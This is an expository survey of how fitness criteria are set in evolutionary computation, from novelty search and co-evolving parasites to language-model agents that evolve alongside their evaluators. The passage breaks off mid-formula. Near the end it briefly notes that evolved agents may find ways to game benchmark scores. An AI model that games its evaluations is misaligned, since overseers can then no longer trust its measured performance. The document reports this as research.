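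Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search doesn't have to try everything, which would take too long, because a great many genotypes lead to the same behaviour. Walls, physics and the robot's body limit what it can do. A two-legged robot can fall over in only so many ways, and after that it has to stay upright for a while to do anything new. Their program also evolves neural networks with NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, so simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones.

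The experiments compared three versions of the same program on two simulated mazes, with 40 runs for each method. One version used novelty search, one rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal, measured in a straight line, and one gave random scores. In the easier maze, novelty search and the goal-based version both succeeded every time, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and the goal-based version about 56,000. The harder maze has dead ends that lead towards the goal, and a robot has to move well away from the goal to reach it.

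| Maze | What the program rewarded | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Stopping close to the goal | 3 of 40 |
| Hard | Nothing (random scores) | 4 of 40 |
| Hard | Stopping somewhere new | 39 of 40 |
| Hard | Stopping at a new distance from the goal | 11 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | Stopping close to the goal | 2 of 100 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | Stopping somewhere new | 5 of 100 |

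(A later passage of the paper gives 4 successes instead of 3 for the goal-based version, which makes no difference to the result.)

The goal-based version did no better than chance because its score led robots into dead ends and kept them there, as the researchers had designed the maze to do. A score based on walking distance through the corridors would have removed the trap, but a designer would have to know the route to write it. The comparison therefore supports novelty search for problems whose intermediate steps nobody can identify in advance. Woolley and Stanley drew the same conclusion from the Picbreeder skull. In the maze paper, novelty search also produced two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those evolved to walk far.

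### Who chooses the space

The last three rows of the table show how much still depends on the designer. Lehman and Stanley described a robot by its stopping point because the task was to reach a place. When they described it by its distance from the goal instead, robots in opposite corners of the maze could count as identical, and the success rate fell from 39 to 11. When they removed two outer walls, robots could score highly by wandering into the empty area outside, where they could always find new places to stop without learning to navigate the maze.

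Other changes mattered less. Recording a robot's position 200 times during its trip, which produces a list of 400 numbers, did not significantly slow the search. Dividing the maze into squares and treating all the robots in one square as the same slowed it significantly only when the squares were very large. With only 16 squares, the program still found solutions, but it needed about 117,000 evaluations on average instead of 35,000. The space can be crude or very detailed as long as it keeps apart the behaviours that lead towards a solution.

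To know which behaviours those are, a designer must already know something about the answer. Novelty measured by symmetry and complexity would leave out colour, just as the weighted sum for the three images did. Lehman and Stanley's program also checks every robot against the goal to determine when to stop. The goal doesn't influence selection, but a person still chose it as the test for success.

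### Learning the space from data

AURORA, a method the roboticist Antoine Cully introduced in 2019, learns the space during the search. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction, so those numbers come to hold the information most useful for rebuilding the input.

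1. The program runs some random controllers and records raw data about each, such as a moving object's path.
2. It trains the autoencoder on these recordings and uses the compressed numbers as each controller's behaviour.
3. It searches for controllers whose behaviours fill the empty parts of this space.
4. It retrains the autoencoder on the new recordings, recalculates the position of everything in the archive and continues.

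DeLeNoX, a 2013 system for designing video game spaceships, had already alternated in this way between exploring a space and rebuilding it. In both systems, two candidates that counted as nearly identical early in a run may count as very different later, even though neither has changed.

The higher-order criterion, M in the earlier notation, is the reconstruction error, and it stays fixed. It favours large differences over important ones. Suppose a population of pictures varies widely in brightness and only slightly in symmetry, the two are unrelated, and the autoencoder can keep only one number per picture. Keeping the brightness reduces the error most, so the program collects light and dark pictures and ignores symmetry, even if symmetry is what a viewer would notice. Ding and colleagues' method, which asks people which of two images is more like a third, is meant to correct this kind of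 mistake. A programmer who uses AURORA no longer has to name the dimensions of behaviour, but still decides what to record, how many numbers to keep and what counts as a good reconstruction.

### Surprise

A result can be new without being unexpected. Suppose a population of robots is evolving in a long corridor, and its average stopping point moves from 1 metre to 2 metres in one generation. One would expect it to reach 3 metres in the next. A robot that then stops at 3 metres has gone further than any before it, but its position was predicted. A robot that stops at 1 metre is unexpected, even though earlier robots stopped there too.

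*Surprise Search* turns this difference into a fitness function. The program predicts the next generation's behaviour from recent generations and scores each candidate by its distance from the prediction. The experiments used Lehman and Stanley's methods and two maze tasks. Surprise search clearly beat goal-based search and solved the mazes about as efficiently as novelty search, though on average it was somewhat faster and more reliable than novelty search. Rewarding departures from a trend can send the search back to places it left too early, whereas an archive of past behaviours discourages such returns. But a person still has to choose the behaviours and the method of prediction, and if the predictions are poor, almost every candidate will score as surprising.

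### Curious agents

Novelty search rewards the most unfamiliar candidate, but people often lose interest well before something becomes that unfamiliar. Psychologists describe this with the Wundt curve, on which pleasure rises with novelty, peaks when novelty is moderate, and then falls. In *The Digital Clockwork Muse* (2001), Rob Saunders and John Gero describe a population of artificial artists they built around this curve.

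Each agent evolves images and keeps a memory of typical examples, which it adjusts a little towards every image it meets. An image's novelty is its distance from the closest example in memory. The agent converts novelty into interest by subtracting one S-shaped curve from another, the first rising early, as things stop being boring, and the second rising later, as they become too strange. With novelty n on a scale from 0 to 1, a possible version is:

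interest(n) = sigmoid(10(n − 0.3)) − sigmoid(10(n − 0.7))

This formula peaks at n = 0.5. Suppose an agent finds image P moderately new and image Q very strange, and then sees many more images like P. Its memory moves towards P and, because Q lies in the same direction, towards Q as well.

| Image | Novelty at first | Interest at first | Novelty later | Interest later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | **0.76** | 0.2 | 0.26 |
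| Q | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.6 | **0.68** |

The agent's ranking has reversed, although the formula is the same and nobody has supplied new preferences. Users of interactive evolution change their minds in a similar way when they get bored. Two agents that start with the same formula may also come to rank the same images differently because they have previously seen different ones.

An agent that finds an image interesting enough also sends it to others, which judge it by their own memories. If a recipient finds it interesting too, it credits the image's creator and can use the image as a starting point for its own work. One agent's discoveries therefore change what another has seen, and so what will interest it next.

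Saunders and Gero varied the amount of novelty that the agents sought. Agents whose ideal level was far from that of the others received little or no credit, because their images were too familiar or too novel for the rest. When the population contained two groups with different ideal levels, it split into cliques whose members mostly rewarded each other. An agent's reputation therefore depended on the preferences of the agents around it, which is a fair model of one aspect of artistic fashion. But credit measures only how well an image's novelty matches those preferences, so a population that drifted into producing ugly images at the right pace would earn as much credit as any other.

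The curve never changes in this scheme. Saunders and Gero chose its shape, each agent's ideal level of novelty and the method of comparing images. The agents' experience determines which pictures currently fall at the peak.

### Colton's invented fitness functions

Novelty and curiosity measures use a fixed formula whose results change with experience. In *Automatic Invention of Fitness Functions with Application to Scene Generation* (2008), the computer scientist Simon Colton tried to have a program invent the formulas themselves. He combined his automated painter, The Painting Fool, with HR, his program that forms theories from examples.

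HR was built for pure mathematics. According to *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems* (2008), a companion paper by Colton, it starts with a few basic concepts, builds new ones using production rules, then looks for relationships between them. Given only the ability to multiply, it came up with refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of their divisors. Nine, for instance, has three divisors and is divisible by three. HR then conjectured that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square. This is true because the number of divisors must itself divide the odd number, so it must be odd, and only perfect squares have an odd number of divisors.

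HR can't pursue every concept, so it scores each one on several measures of interestingness. The user gives each measure a weight, and HR builds its next concepts from the concept with the highest weighted total.

Colton applied the same method to pictures of city skylines and flower arrangements. In an earlier version of the system, he had written the fitness function himself, basing it on correlations between the features of objects in a scene.

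1. The program generates a number of random scenes of one type, such as skylines.
2. It passes features of these scenes to HR.
3. HR forms concepts and theories that link the features.
4. The program tries out these theories as fitness functions and evolves new scenes that score highly on them.
5. The Painting Fool renders the resulting scenes with simulated art materials.

A theory can become a fitness score. Suppose, for example, that HR has the height and position of each of five buildings and forms the concept "taller than the building on its left". The fitness function could then count the buildings that fit this concept. A skyline with heights 2, 5, 3, 4, 1 scores 2, and one with heights 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 scores 4, the maximum. Evolution would turn random skylines into staircases, even though no one had specified staircases as a goal.

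Colton reports that the system produced scenes maximising a fitness function "we had not explicitly specified". In *Twenty-Five Years of The Painting Fool Project* (2026), Colton and Pérez Ferrer recall surprising cityscapes in which buildings stood on top of each other. A formula like the one in the example would allow such results, since it doesn't require buildings to stand on the ground. A human designer would probably have assumed that requirement and either written it in or chosen a formula that implied it.

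Johnson considers this the closest anyone had come to automating critical reasoning about art, and compares it to students noticing what their first attempts have in common and deciding to develop it. But he objects that HR extracts a compact description of the images without appreciating them as art, and that the ability to form a coherent theory is itself a rather abstract aesthetic measure, which Colton chose. Johnson thinks this choice is reasonable as long as one admits it, and suspects that some such measure is always needed in the end.

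The objection about appreciation is convincing. HR's measures apply to concepts, so a concept can score highly because of its place in a theory even if the pictures it leads to are dull. No step in the procedure corrects for this. When the buildings piled up, the system could not tell a happy accident from a mistake, and Colton, not the system, found the result interesting. Johnson himself wonders whether human appreciation is any more sophisticated than finding a compact description. Even if it isn't, people form their descriptions by looking at the finished pictures, and they can reject a theory whose pictures bore them.

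The objection about the abstract measure is correct but less damaging. In the notation of the three images, a preference model adjusts only the weights w, while HR also invents the features and the form of f. Colton fixed M, the weighted measure of what makes a concept interesting, along with the basic features and the production rules. Every system that selects by score needs something of this kind. But an abstract M leaves much more open than a formula for good skylines, and the same M can lead to different fitness functions for buildings and for flowers. HR therefore chose which pattern to pursue, using a standard that Colton had set.

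Colton argued in 2008 that automated painters should eventually develop their own aesthetic, which would make any fixed measure of good art irrelevant. In 2026, Colton and Pérez Ferrer still find it reasonable to say that the creativity in such systems comes more from the programmer than from the software.

### Models that propose the next goal

HR's only information about cities was the features that Colton supplied. A large language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing what people find worth doing, and researchers have begun to use such models to generate goals for a search. In the soft-robot experiment, by contrast, a person supplied the word "adorably" and the model only compared finished robots.

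*OMNI* (2023) addresses a weakness of purely numerical measures. A learning agent should practise tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, and a program can find these by tracking the agent's progress. But any task has endless minor variations, such as collecting three, four or five pieces of wood. An agent can make progress on each without learning much, and a distance formula would count them all as different. OMNI therefore uses a language model to judge which of the learnable tasks are also interesting, given what the agent can already do. In the researchers' tests, agents trained this way learned more than agents whose tasks were picked at random or by learning progress alone. The agents learned by trial and error and did not evolve, but the same method could select targets for an evolutionary algorithm.

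In OMNI, the model chose among existing tasks. In its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model writes new tasks in code, including the simulated environment and the reward function that scores the agent. The model sees only a small batch of related earlier tasks when it writes, because the whole archive would not fit into its input. A second step therefore compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive and asks a model whether it is interesting, for example novel, surprising or worthwhile. The researchers compare this to scientists who get an idea from a few papers and then search the literature to check whether it is new. They also note that models often judge a solution more easily than they produce a good one, which is a reason to separate the two steps.

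This procedure is close to novelty search, but uses a model's rating instead of a distance formula. The archive still grows and changes what counts as new. Nobody has to define the space in which novelty is measured, but it can't be inspected either. In Lehman and Stanley's maze, one can calculate why a robot scored 5, whereas the explanation a model generates for rating a task worthwhile may not match how it produced the rating.

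A second line of research applies such models to artificial life. ASAL, which Akarsh Kumar and colleagues released in 2024, searches for simulated worlds using CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a common space, with pictures close to their descriptions. ASAL can search for a world whose images match a phrase that a person enters. It can also search for worlds that keep producing new images, by comparing each image with the most similar earlier one from the same world. This is the novelty formula with k = 1, measured in a space learned from captioned pictures. When ASAL scored simple grid worlds this way, it ranked Conway's Game of Life, which people have studied for decades because of its variety, near the top.

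ASAL++ (2025) replaces the person who enters the phrase with Gemma 3, the model that also judged the soft robots. The program gives Gemma 3 pictures of how a simulation has developed so far and prompts it for a new target. It then evolves the simulation towards that target and repeats the process with the result. The tests took place in Lenia, a world of smooth, blob-like patterns that can move and change shape. The programmer chooses whether each round aims only at the latest target or a single simulation must pass through all the targets in order. The first version produced more visually novel results, while the second produced development that was more coherent and easier to interpret.

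Expedition and Expansion, another method from 2025, uses proposed goals only part of the time. For most of the search, it mutates unusual patterns as novelty search does. When the nearby possibilities run out, it has a vision-language model describe an interesting pattern that the search has not found yet, then looks for something that fits the description. In Flow Lenia, a variant of Lenia, this found more diverse patterns than the existing methods it was compared with. Patterns found by pursuing the proposed goals also disproportionately influenced later discoveries.

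These goals may avoid the problem that Woolley and Stanley found when they made the skull a target. In ASAL++, the model proposes each target based on what the simulation has already produced, so the next target can be within reach and a later one can build on it. Picbreeder's users also built on earlier results, but they chose pictures they had already seen, while the model has to describe its target before anyone knows whether the simulation can produce it. If it can't, the search will return whatever gets the highest matching score, which may be an image that only CLIP associates with the words.

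A model that proposes goals gives an evolutionary system criteria that its programmer did not write and may not have thought of. The model draws these criteria from human culture, which *OMNI* presents as an advantage because its stated aim is to emulate human judgement of what is interesting. However, the training data does not describe patterns that people would come to value only after years of living with them, so the model is unlikely to propose them. Novelty search could still find such a pattern, but would score it no higher than any other new arrangement.

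## Fitness set by other evolving populations

Researchers have used co-evolution, in which a candidate's opponents evolve too, to evolve programs against test cases, songs against listeners, and game strategies against each other. It can keep a population changing long after a search with a fixed fitness function would have stalled, but the changes don't always produce better candidates.

### Relative fitness

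The relative fitness of a candidate x is its average result against the members of a second population, Y:

f(x; Y) = (1/n) · [g(x, y₁) + … + g(x, yₙ)]

Here n is the number of members in Y, and g(x, y) is the result of one contest, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces* explains that when solutions evolve against test cases, a solution's fitness is proportional to the number of tests it solves, and a test's fitness to the number of solutions that fail it.

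Two short programs are meant to sort three numbers into ascending order. Each compares two neighbouring positions at a time and swaps the numbers if the larger one comes first. Program A compares positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3. Program B makes the same comparisons in the opposite order. Each fails to sort just one of the eight possible sequences of zeros and ones. A turns 110 into 101, and B turns 100 into 010.

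| Tests in Y | f(A; Y) | f(B; Y) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight sequences, once each | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 110, 110, 110, 100 | 0.25 | **0.75** |
| 110, 100, 100, 100 | **0.75** | 0.25 |

The programs and the rule g are the same in every row. If most programs are copies of A, most of them fail the test 110, so that test multiplies and gives B the advantage. Once B is common, the test 100 multiplies and A becomes more common again. In the notation of the three images, each test's weight is its share of Y, which changes as the tests reproduce. But the programmer still fixes g, the rule for what counts as sorted. A program that makes A's two comparisons and then repeats the first one sorts all eight sequences, so it scores 1 against any Y.

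### Sorting networks and their parasites

The best-known early experiment used the same task with 16 numbers. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks, which are fixed lists of compare-and-swap steps called exchanges. Researchers had reduced the number of exchanges needed for 16 numbers from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969, and 60 was still the record when Hillis wrote. A network that sorts every sequence of 16 zeros and ones also sorts any other 16 numbers, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests are enough to show whether it works.

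Hillis first evolved the networks alone. He placed 65,536 of them on a grid and scored each by the fraction of randomly sampled sequences it sorted. He then bred from the better half, pairing nearby networks. Each genotype held two copies of its instructions. Where the copies differed, the network included both, so its length could vary between 60 and 120 exchanges. He also gave every network the first 32 exchanges used in most of the best designs. The shortest working network from these runs had 65 exchanges.

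He saw two problems. Populations settled on a reasonable network that they could not improve without first making it worse. Most tests also became too easy after a few generations. Program A passes seven of the eight tests in the small example, so a random test is unlikely to reveal its flaw.

Hillis then added a second population of "parasites", each a set of 10 to 20 test sequences. A network's score came from the parasite at its grid location, and the parasite's score was the number of its tests that the network failed. When many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exposed it spread, and selection then favored networks without it. Runs without parasites tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but runs with parasites did not, even after tens of thousands. They also ran faster, because a few hard tests could replace many easy ones. The best network had 61 exchanges, one more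 than the record.

Hillis also tried varying the tests over time and across the grid without evolving them, but he describes only the parasites in detail, so it is unclear how much of the improvement from 65 to 61 came from competition with the parasites and how much from varied tests. The parasites influenced which mistakes lowered a network's fitness most at any given time, but they couldn't change what counted as a mistake, because a correct network had to sort all 65,536 sequences with or without them.

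### Singers and critics

Music has no test of correctness like the one for a sorted list. In the 1990s, Peter Todd and Gregory Werner built a model in which both songs and the taste for them evolve. It follows Darwin's idea that male birdsong evolved through female choice. Male composers carry tunes, and female critics use them to choose mates. *Computational Evolutionary Musicology* (Miranda and Todd, 2007) describes the model in detail.

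A tune has 32 notes, drawn from 24 pitches over two octaves. A critic's taste is a table of 24 rows and 24 columns, with each entry giving the probability she assigns to one pitch following another. Each generation has four steps:

1. Every critic scores the tunes of the same number of randomly chosen composers.
2. She mates with the composer of the tune she scores highest, so a popular composer can have many mates and an unpopular one none.
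3. Each pair has one child of random sex, which inherits a mixture of its parents' musical traits and preferences, with some mutations.
4. The program removes a random third of the population.

No higher-order function M scores the critics, and nothing keeps their tables from changing. Each critic has exactly one child per generation, so no taste directly leads to more offspring than another. Tastes can still spread along with songs. A popular composer passes on both his tune and the preferences he inherited, and because his mother chose his father for the song he sang, those preferences are likely to favour tunes like his own.

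Todd and Werner tried several rules for turning a critic's table into a score. The simplest adds up the entries for all the transitions in a tune, which rewards tunes that match the critic's expectations. Another, a "global" preference, judges the tune's transitions as a whole. A third rewards surprise by taking the probability of the most expected note at each transition and subtracting the probability of the note that was sung. For example, if the table gives E a probability of 0.8 after A and C a probability of 0.1, moving from A to E adds 0.8 under the simplest rule and nothing under the surprise rule. Moving from A to C adds 0.1 under the simplest rule and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 under the surprise rule.

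Under the surprise rule, a tune scores well only if it keeps reaching notes like A, after which the critic strongly expects a particular note, and then plays a different one. Random notes score less well because some of them land on notes like D, after which the critic considers all 24 pitches equally likely and nothing can surprise her. According to Miranda and Todd, this rule led to structured melodies and a continual turnover of different tunes.

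Todd's *Simulating the Evolution of Musical Behavior* describes two populations in which each critic heard twenty composers. In one, critics had global preferences that did not co-evolve with the songs, and the songs became less diverse over time. In the other, critics had co-evolving preferences for surprise, and the songs formed two tight clusters, like two species, between generations 600 and 800. Because the populations differed both in the type of preference and in whether it evolved, comparing them can't separate the two effects. Werner and Todd's *Too many love songs* (1997) supports a role for surprise. According to its abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, variety and the rate of innovation were greatest when critics combined inherited preferences with a desire for surprise. Both also increased when critics chose from a small pool, probably because a critic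 who hears only a few composers often settles for one that most other critics would reject.

Todd and Werner's critics are the clearest early case of evolved aesthetic criteria, since all 576 numbers in a critic's table could change without a target. But the researchers fixed the length of the tunes, the pitches, the number of composers each critic heard and the surprise rule used for scoring. The tables covered only pairs of neighbouring notes, so no critic could evolve a preference for melodies that return to their opening phrase.

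The critics' first tables came from folk tunes. Miranda and Todd call it a puzzling question where such expectations would come from if nobody built them in. Todd suggests letting critics learn them from the songs of their own or the previous generation, which he expects would make the songs change even faster. (Other researchers have reversed this relationship, using evolved preferences to guide what an individual learns during its life.)

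### Predicting an exact score

Evaluators can also evolve under a fixed standard. In *Coevolution of Fitness Predictors*, Schmidt and Lipson (2008) worked on symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. An exact score requires comparing each formula with all the data, which is slow when there are many formulas. A fitness predictor is an evaluator that estimates this score with less computation. In an earlier paper, *Co-evolution of Fitness Maximizers and Fitness Predictors*, they trained predictors to tell good solutions from bad ones.

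Suppose the data are the squares of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each predictor uses only two of the five points. The table gives the average error of two candidate formulas.

| Formula | Exact error, all five points | Predictor 1 (x = 0 and 2) | Predictor 2 (x = 1 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2.4 | **0** | 4.5 |
| x² + 1 | **1.0** | 1.0 | **1.0** |

Predictor 1 ranks 2x higher because 2x happens to match the data at both of the predictor's points. Predictor 2 greatly overestimates the error of 2x but ranks the formulas correctly. If M counts correct comparisons, Predictor 1 scores 0 and Predictor 2 scores 1. The predictors change, but M and the exact measure stay the same.

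Unlike the painting classifiers, which evolution fooled in every round, the predictors can be checked by exact calculation. If predictor 1 causes 2x to spread, that calculation will expose the mistake without a person having to judge the formula. A predictor doesn't have to reproduce the exact score, as in the second example, and Schmidt and Lipson see this as an opportunity to adjust selection pressure and keep the solutions varied. In their tests, the method performed well as randomly generated problems became more complex, found solutions more reliably, and reduced bloat, the tendency of evolved formulas to grow longer without getting better. The predictors reduce the computation needed to reach the original goal but can't replace that goal.

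### Cycling, disengagement and change without progress

When selection doesn't use an exact measure of quality, a population can keep beating its latest opponents without getting better. Suppose each new champion at rock-paper-scissors only has to beat the previous one, and a win scores 1 point, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors, restarting the cycle. Every champion scores 1 against its predecessor but averages only 0.5 against all three moves.

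An archive of past champions changes which candidate wins. Suppose scissors is the latest champion, and a new all-rounder scores 0.6 on average against each of rock, paper and scissors.

| Candidate | Against the latest champion, scissors | Against an archive of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | **1** | 0.5 |
| Paper | 0 | 0.5 |
| Scissors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All-rounder | 0.6 | **0.6** |

When candidates are scored only against the latest champion, the all-rounder loses its place to rock. Scoring against the archive favors the all-rounder because a candidate can no longer gain by beating the current champion while losing to earlier ones. Cycling appears in a run's data as sets of three champions in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Finding these sets requires matches between champions from different rounds.

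Disengagement happens when one side always wins. If every test defeats every program, all the programs score 0 and all the tests score 1, so selection can't favour any of them and both populations drift at random. This resembles the bootstrap problem, except that it can begin at any point in a run if one population gets too far ahead.

*Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) takes its remedy from natural parasites, which vary in virulence, or how much they harm their hosts. The remedy is to give a parasite its highest fitness for winning most of its contests instead of all of them. If s is the share of contests it wins, one formula with this effect is:

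fitness = 2(s/v) − (s/v)²

Fitness peaks at s = v. With v = 0.75, a test that defeats three quarters of the programs has a fitness of 1, while one that defeats all of them has a fitness of only 0.89. The first test is also more useful, because it distinguishes the better programs from the rest. The method helped in a simple model, and the results on sorting networks suggest that it can help in practice. But it has to act before the populations separate completely, because once every test defeats every program, all the tests again have equal fitness. Reducing virulence also adds v to the fitness criterion, and a person must choose its value.

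Relative scores may also fail to show whether a population is improving. If two populations improve equally fast, each may keep winning about half its contests. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. The name also appears in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which AI agents evolve together with their evaluators. Scores could stay just as level if both populations were cycling through the same strategies without improving, and a rising score may only mean that the opponents got worse. The usual way to check for progress is to test candidates against fixed opponents that play no part in selection, although these tests can reveal improvement only in the skills needed to beat those opponents.

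### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studies archives and fixed opponents together in Core War, a 1984 programming game. Programs called warriors run in the same simulated memory, typically a loop of 8,000 cells, and the last one running wins. The memory doesn't separate code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponents' instructions. Some warriors scatter instructions that stop any program that runs them, while others survive by copying themselves.

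At each time step, the surviving warriors share a fixed amount of fitness, which rewards both staying alive and eliminating others. In a battle of 100 steps between two warriors, if one crashes after 40 steps, it scores 0.4 and the survivor scores 1.6. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 mini modifies warriors when given their code and a prompt to improve it. Within each round, a quality-diversity algorithm keeps the best warrior of each type, where the type depends on how much memory a warrior uses and how many threads (parallel processes) it starts. The best warrior of the round then joins the opponents for the next round.

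The researchers first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 warriors written by people. Of these human warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But on average, an evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% of them, so evolution against one fixed opponent had mostly produced specialists.

They then ran 96 series of rounds from different starting warriors and tested each champion against 317 human-written warriors that were not used for selection. On average, the share of these warriors that a champion could beat or tie with rose over the rounds. One evolved warrior beat 80% of them. When the program used up to ten past champions as opponents instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors triplets fell by 77%.

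Performance against the human warriors still improved whatever the archive length, even when the program kept only the latest champion and cycles were most common. Cycling and progress can therefore occur together, so counting cycles doesn't replace testing against fixed opponents.

The archive also makes the fitness function more stable over time. The newest champion is one of two opponents in the second round but one of ten in the tenth, so each addition changes the function less. Kumar and colleagues partly expected the champions within a run to change more slowly for this reason. Champions from different runs also became more alike in how they performed against the human warriors, which the researchers had not expected, although their code remained as varied as before. This tendency was weak and only showed up across many runs. Still, the changing fitness function seems to have drawn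 these populations towards the same general-purpose behaviour.

### FAMOU and its pool of champions

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, used a growing pool of opponents for a capture-the-flag game at sea between two teams of three. Their system, FAMOU, starts with four strategies written by hand. A language model rewrites the complete code, which runs to between 500 and 1,700 lines, after receiving the results against each opponent. A strategy's fitness is a weighted average:

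F(c) = w₁ · result(c, o₁) + … + wₙ · result(c, oₙ)

Here c is the strategy and o₁ to oₙ are the opponents. The result can be the win rate or a measure of the points the strategy scores. Each new champion joins the pool with a high weight, so later strategies have to do well against it too. FAMOU also finds the opponent the champion does worst against, doubles its weight and reduces the other weights so that the total is still 1.

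Suppose there are four opponents with weights of 0.25 each. Strategy D wins 90% of its games against the first three and 20% against the fourth, while strategy E wins 75% and 50%. D's weighted win rate is higher, at 0.725 to E's 0.688. If the fourth opponent's weight doubles to 0.5, the others fall to about 0.17 each, and E leads by 0.625 to 0.55. The ranking reverses as it did with the three images, but here the program changes the weights in response to a champion's weakness. People still wrote the doubling rule and the rules of the game.

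Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with two other systems that also use language models to evolve code, but against a fixed set of opponents. All three ran for 400 iterations. The table shows average win rates over three runs with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| System | Against five opponents used during evolution | Against five held-out opponents |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74.3% | **61.7%** |
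| ShinkaEvolve | **78.0%** | 34.2% |
| OpenEvolve | 68.8% | 31.2% |

ShinkaEvolve did slightly better than FAMOU against familiar opponents but lost most of its games against new ones held out for testing. If the researchers had tested only against familiar opponents, ShinkaEvolve would have looked like the better system. At a 2026 competition, a strategy evolved by FAMOU came first with real hardware and third in simulation.

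The contribution of the champions in the pool is less clear, because FAMOU also used more computation per iteration than the other systems and retested promising strategies over 20 games per opponent instead of three. The retesting mattered because scores from three games had almost no correlation (0.11) with scores from longer tests, so a system that relied on them was selecting largely on luck.

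The researchers also removed the parts of FAMOU one at a time, using another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, and a score that combined wins and margins. The full system scored 0.521. It scored 0.450 without new champions in the pool, 0.385 without the longer tests and 0.424 without the changing weights. With all three removed it scored 0.432, higher than with only the longer tests or only the changing weights removed. Each figure comes from a single run, and three runs of the full system with the same model had a standard deviation of 0.108. Leaving out the champions lowered the score by only 0.071, so their benefit could be due to chance, although FAMOU as a whole clearly did better against unfamiliar opponents.

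## AI agents that evolve together with their evaluators

FAMOU's strategies faced changing opponents, but the rules of capture the flag still decided who won. Researchers also evolve AI agents for work that has no such rules, like writing scientific papers. An agent here is a language model plus the code and prompts that let it act, for instance by editing files or running programs. Evolution changes the code and prompts but not the model.

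### Improvement against a fixed benchmark

Most such systems use a fitness function supplied from outside. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, a language model reads earlier high-scoring programs and proposes new ones. An external evaluator then runs and scores the programs, and fixed rules determine which become parents, as Qu, Zheng and colleagues explain in *CORAL* (2026). Their own system lets the agents decide what to read, when to test and which notes to leave for each other, but it keeps the evaluator fixed and hides its details from them. On a task that scores code by how many processor cycles it takes, four agents lowered the best known count from 1,363 to 1,103.

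The Gödel Machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is beneficial. The Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines are coding agents that also edit their own code, but they use a coding benchmark instead of a proof, and the search favours versions that score well on it. The Huxley version chooses which agent to modify by pooling each agent's results with those of its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 7 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 20 of 50, while agent B passes 6 of 10 and its descendants pass 35 of 50. B's pooled rate is 41/60, or 0.68, and A's is 27/60, or 0.45, so the search will usually build on B.

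*Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also evolves the programs that improve solutions. These "optimizers" write prompts that a language model uses to revise solutions to geometry problems, and they revise each other in the same way. A fixed formula scores the solutions, but an optimizer's gains depend on when it is tested. Raising an early solution from 0.40 to 0.60 may be easier than raising a late one from 0.90 to 0.92. Escher-Loop therefore gives several optimizers the same solutions to revise and updates their Elo ratings, as in chess, based on which optimizer gets the better result.

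These ratings are a higher-order criterion, but they score the optimizers that produce candidates, not the evaluators that judge them. On the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, Escher-Loop reached an average best score of 0.963, while a hand-written optimizer reached 0.786. Randomly changing the ratings lowered Escher-Loop's score to 0.739. On circle packing, a fixed pool of 50 hand-picked optimizers scored 0.988 and Escher-Loop scored 0.987, so the benefit of evolving the optimizers depends on the problem.

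A count of cycles or spheres remains a good measure however much the candidates improve, but many benchmarks do not. Agents may eventually pass every test, so that their scores no longer distinguish them, or find ways to game the score. Some tasks have no benchmark. For example, there are thousands of records of which papers human reviewers accepted, but these don't provide a score for a paper that an agent has just written. An evaluator trained or evolved on those decisions could score it, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine uses such an evaluator.

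### Epochs, anchors and erasure

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, first released in June 2026, divide the search into epochs. The evaluator stays fixed during an epoch and can change only at its end. When the task is to write papers, the search works as follows:

1. It starts with a workspace that contains a writer, a reviewer and a "meta-agent" that can edit all the code in the workspace, including its own. Each successful edit produces a new workspace, which joins an archive.
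2. One reviewer is frozen, and it judges the papers of every writer in the archive.
3. Meanwhile, the program tests the other reviewers in the archive on an anchor, a fixed set of human-written papers with known accept or reject decisions.
4. At a checkpoint, the reviewer with the best score on the anchor takes over. The current one stays if there is a tie.
5. After a replacement, the program erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. It keeps the writers, their papers and all scores that did not involve that reviewer.

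Erasing old scores prevents the program from comparing scores given under different standards. If a lenient reviewer accepted 9 of writer A's 10 papers and a strict one accepted 6 of writer B's 10, A would seem better even if B's papers were stronger. The program re-evaluates old writers only when the search returns to them, and it can reuse their saved papers. Each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the last. Even if every checkpoint required repeating all earlier evaluations, the repeats would add up to at most twice the total budget.

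The program does not rank candidates by their raw success rate, because a short lucky streak would then beat a long good record. It uses a cautious estimate called the best-belief score:

best-belief = the 5th percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

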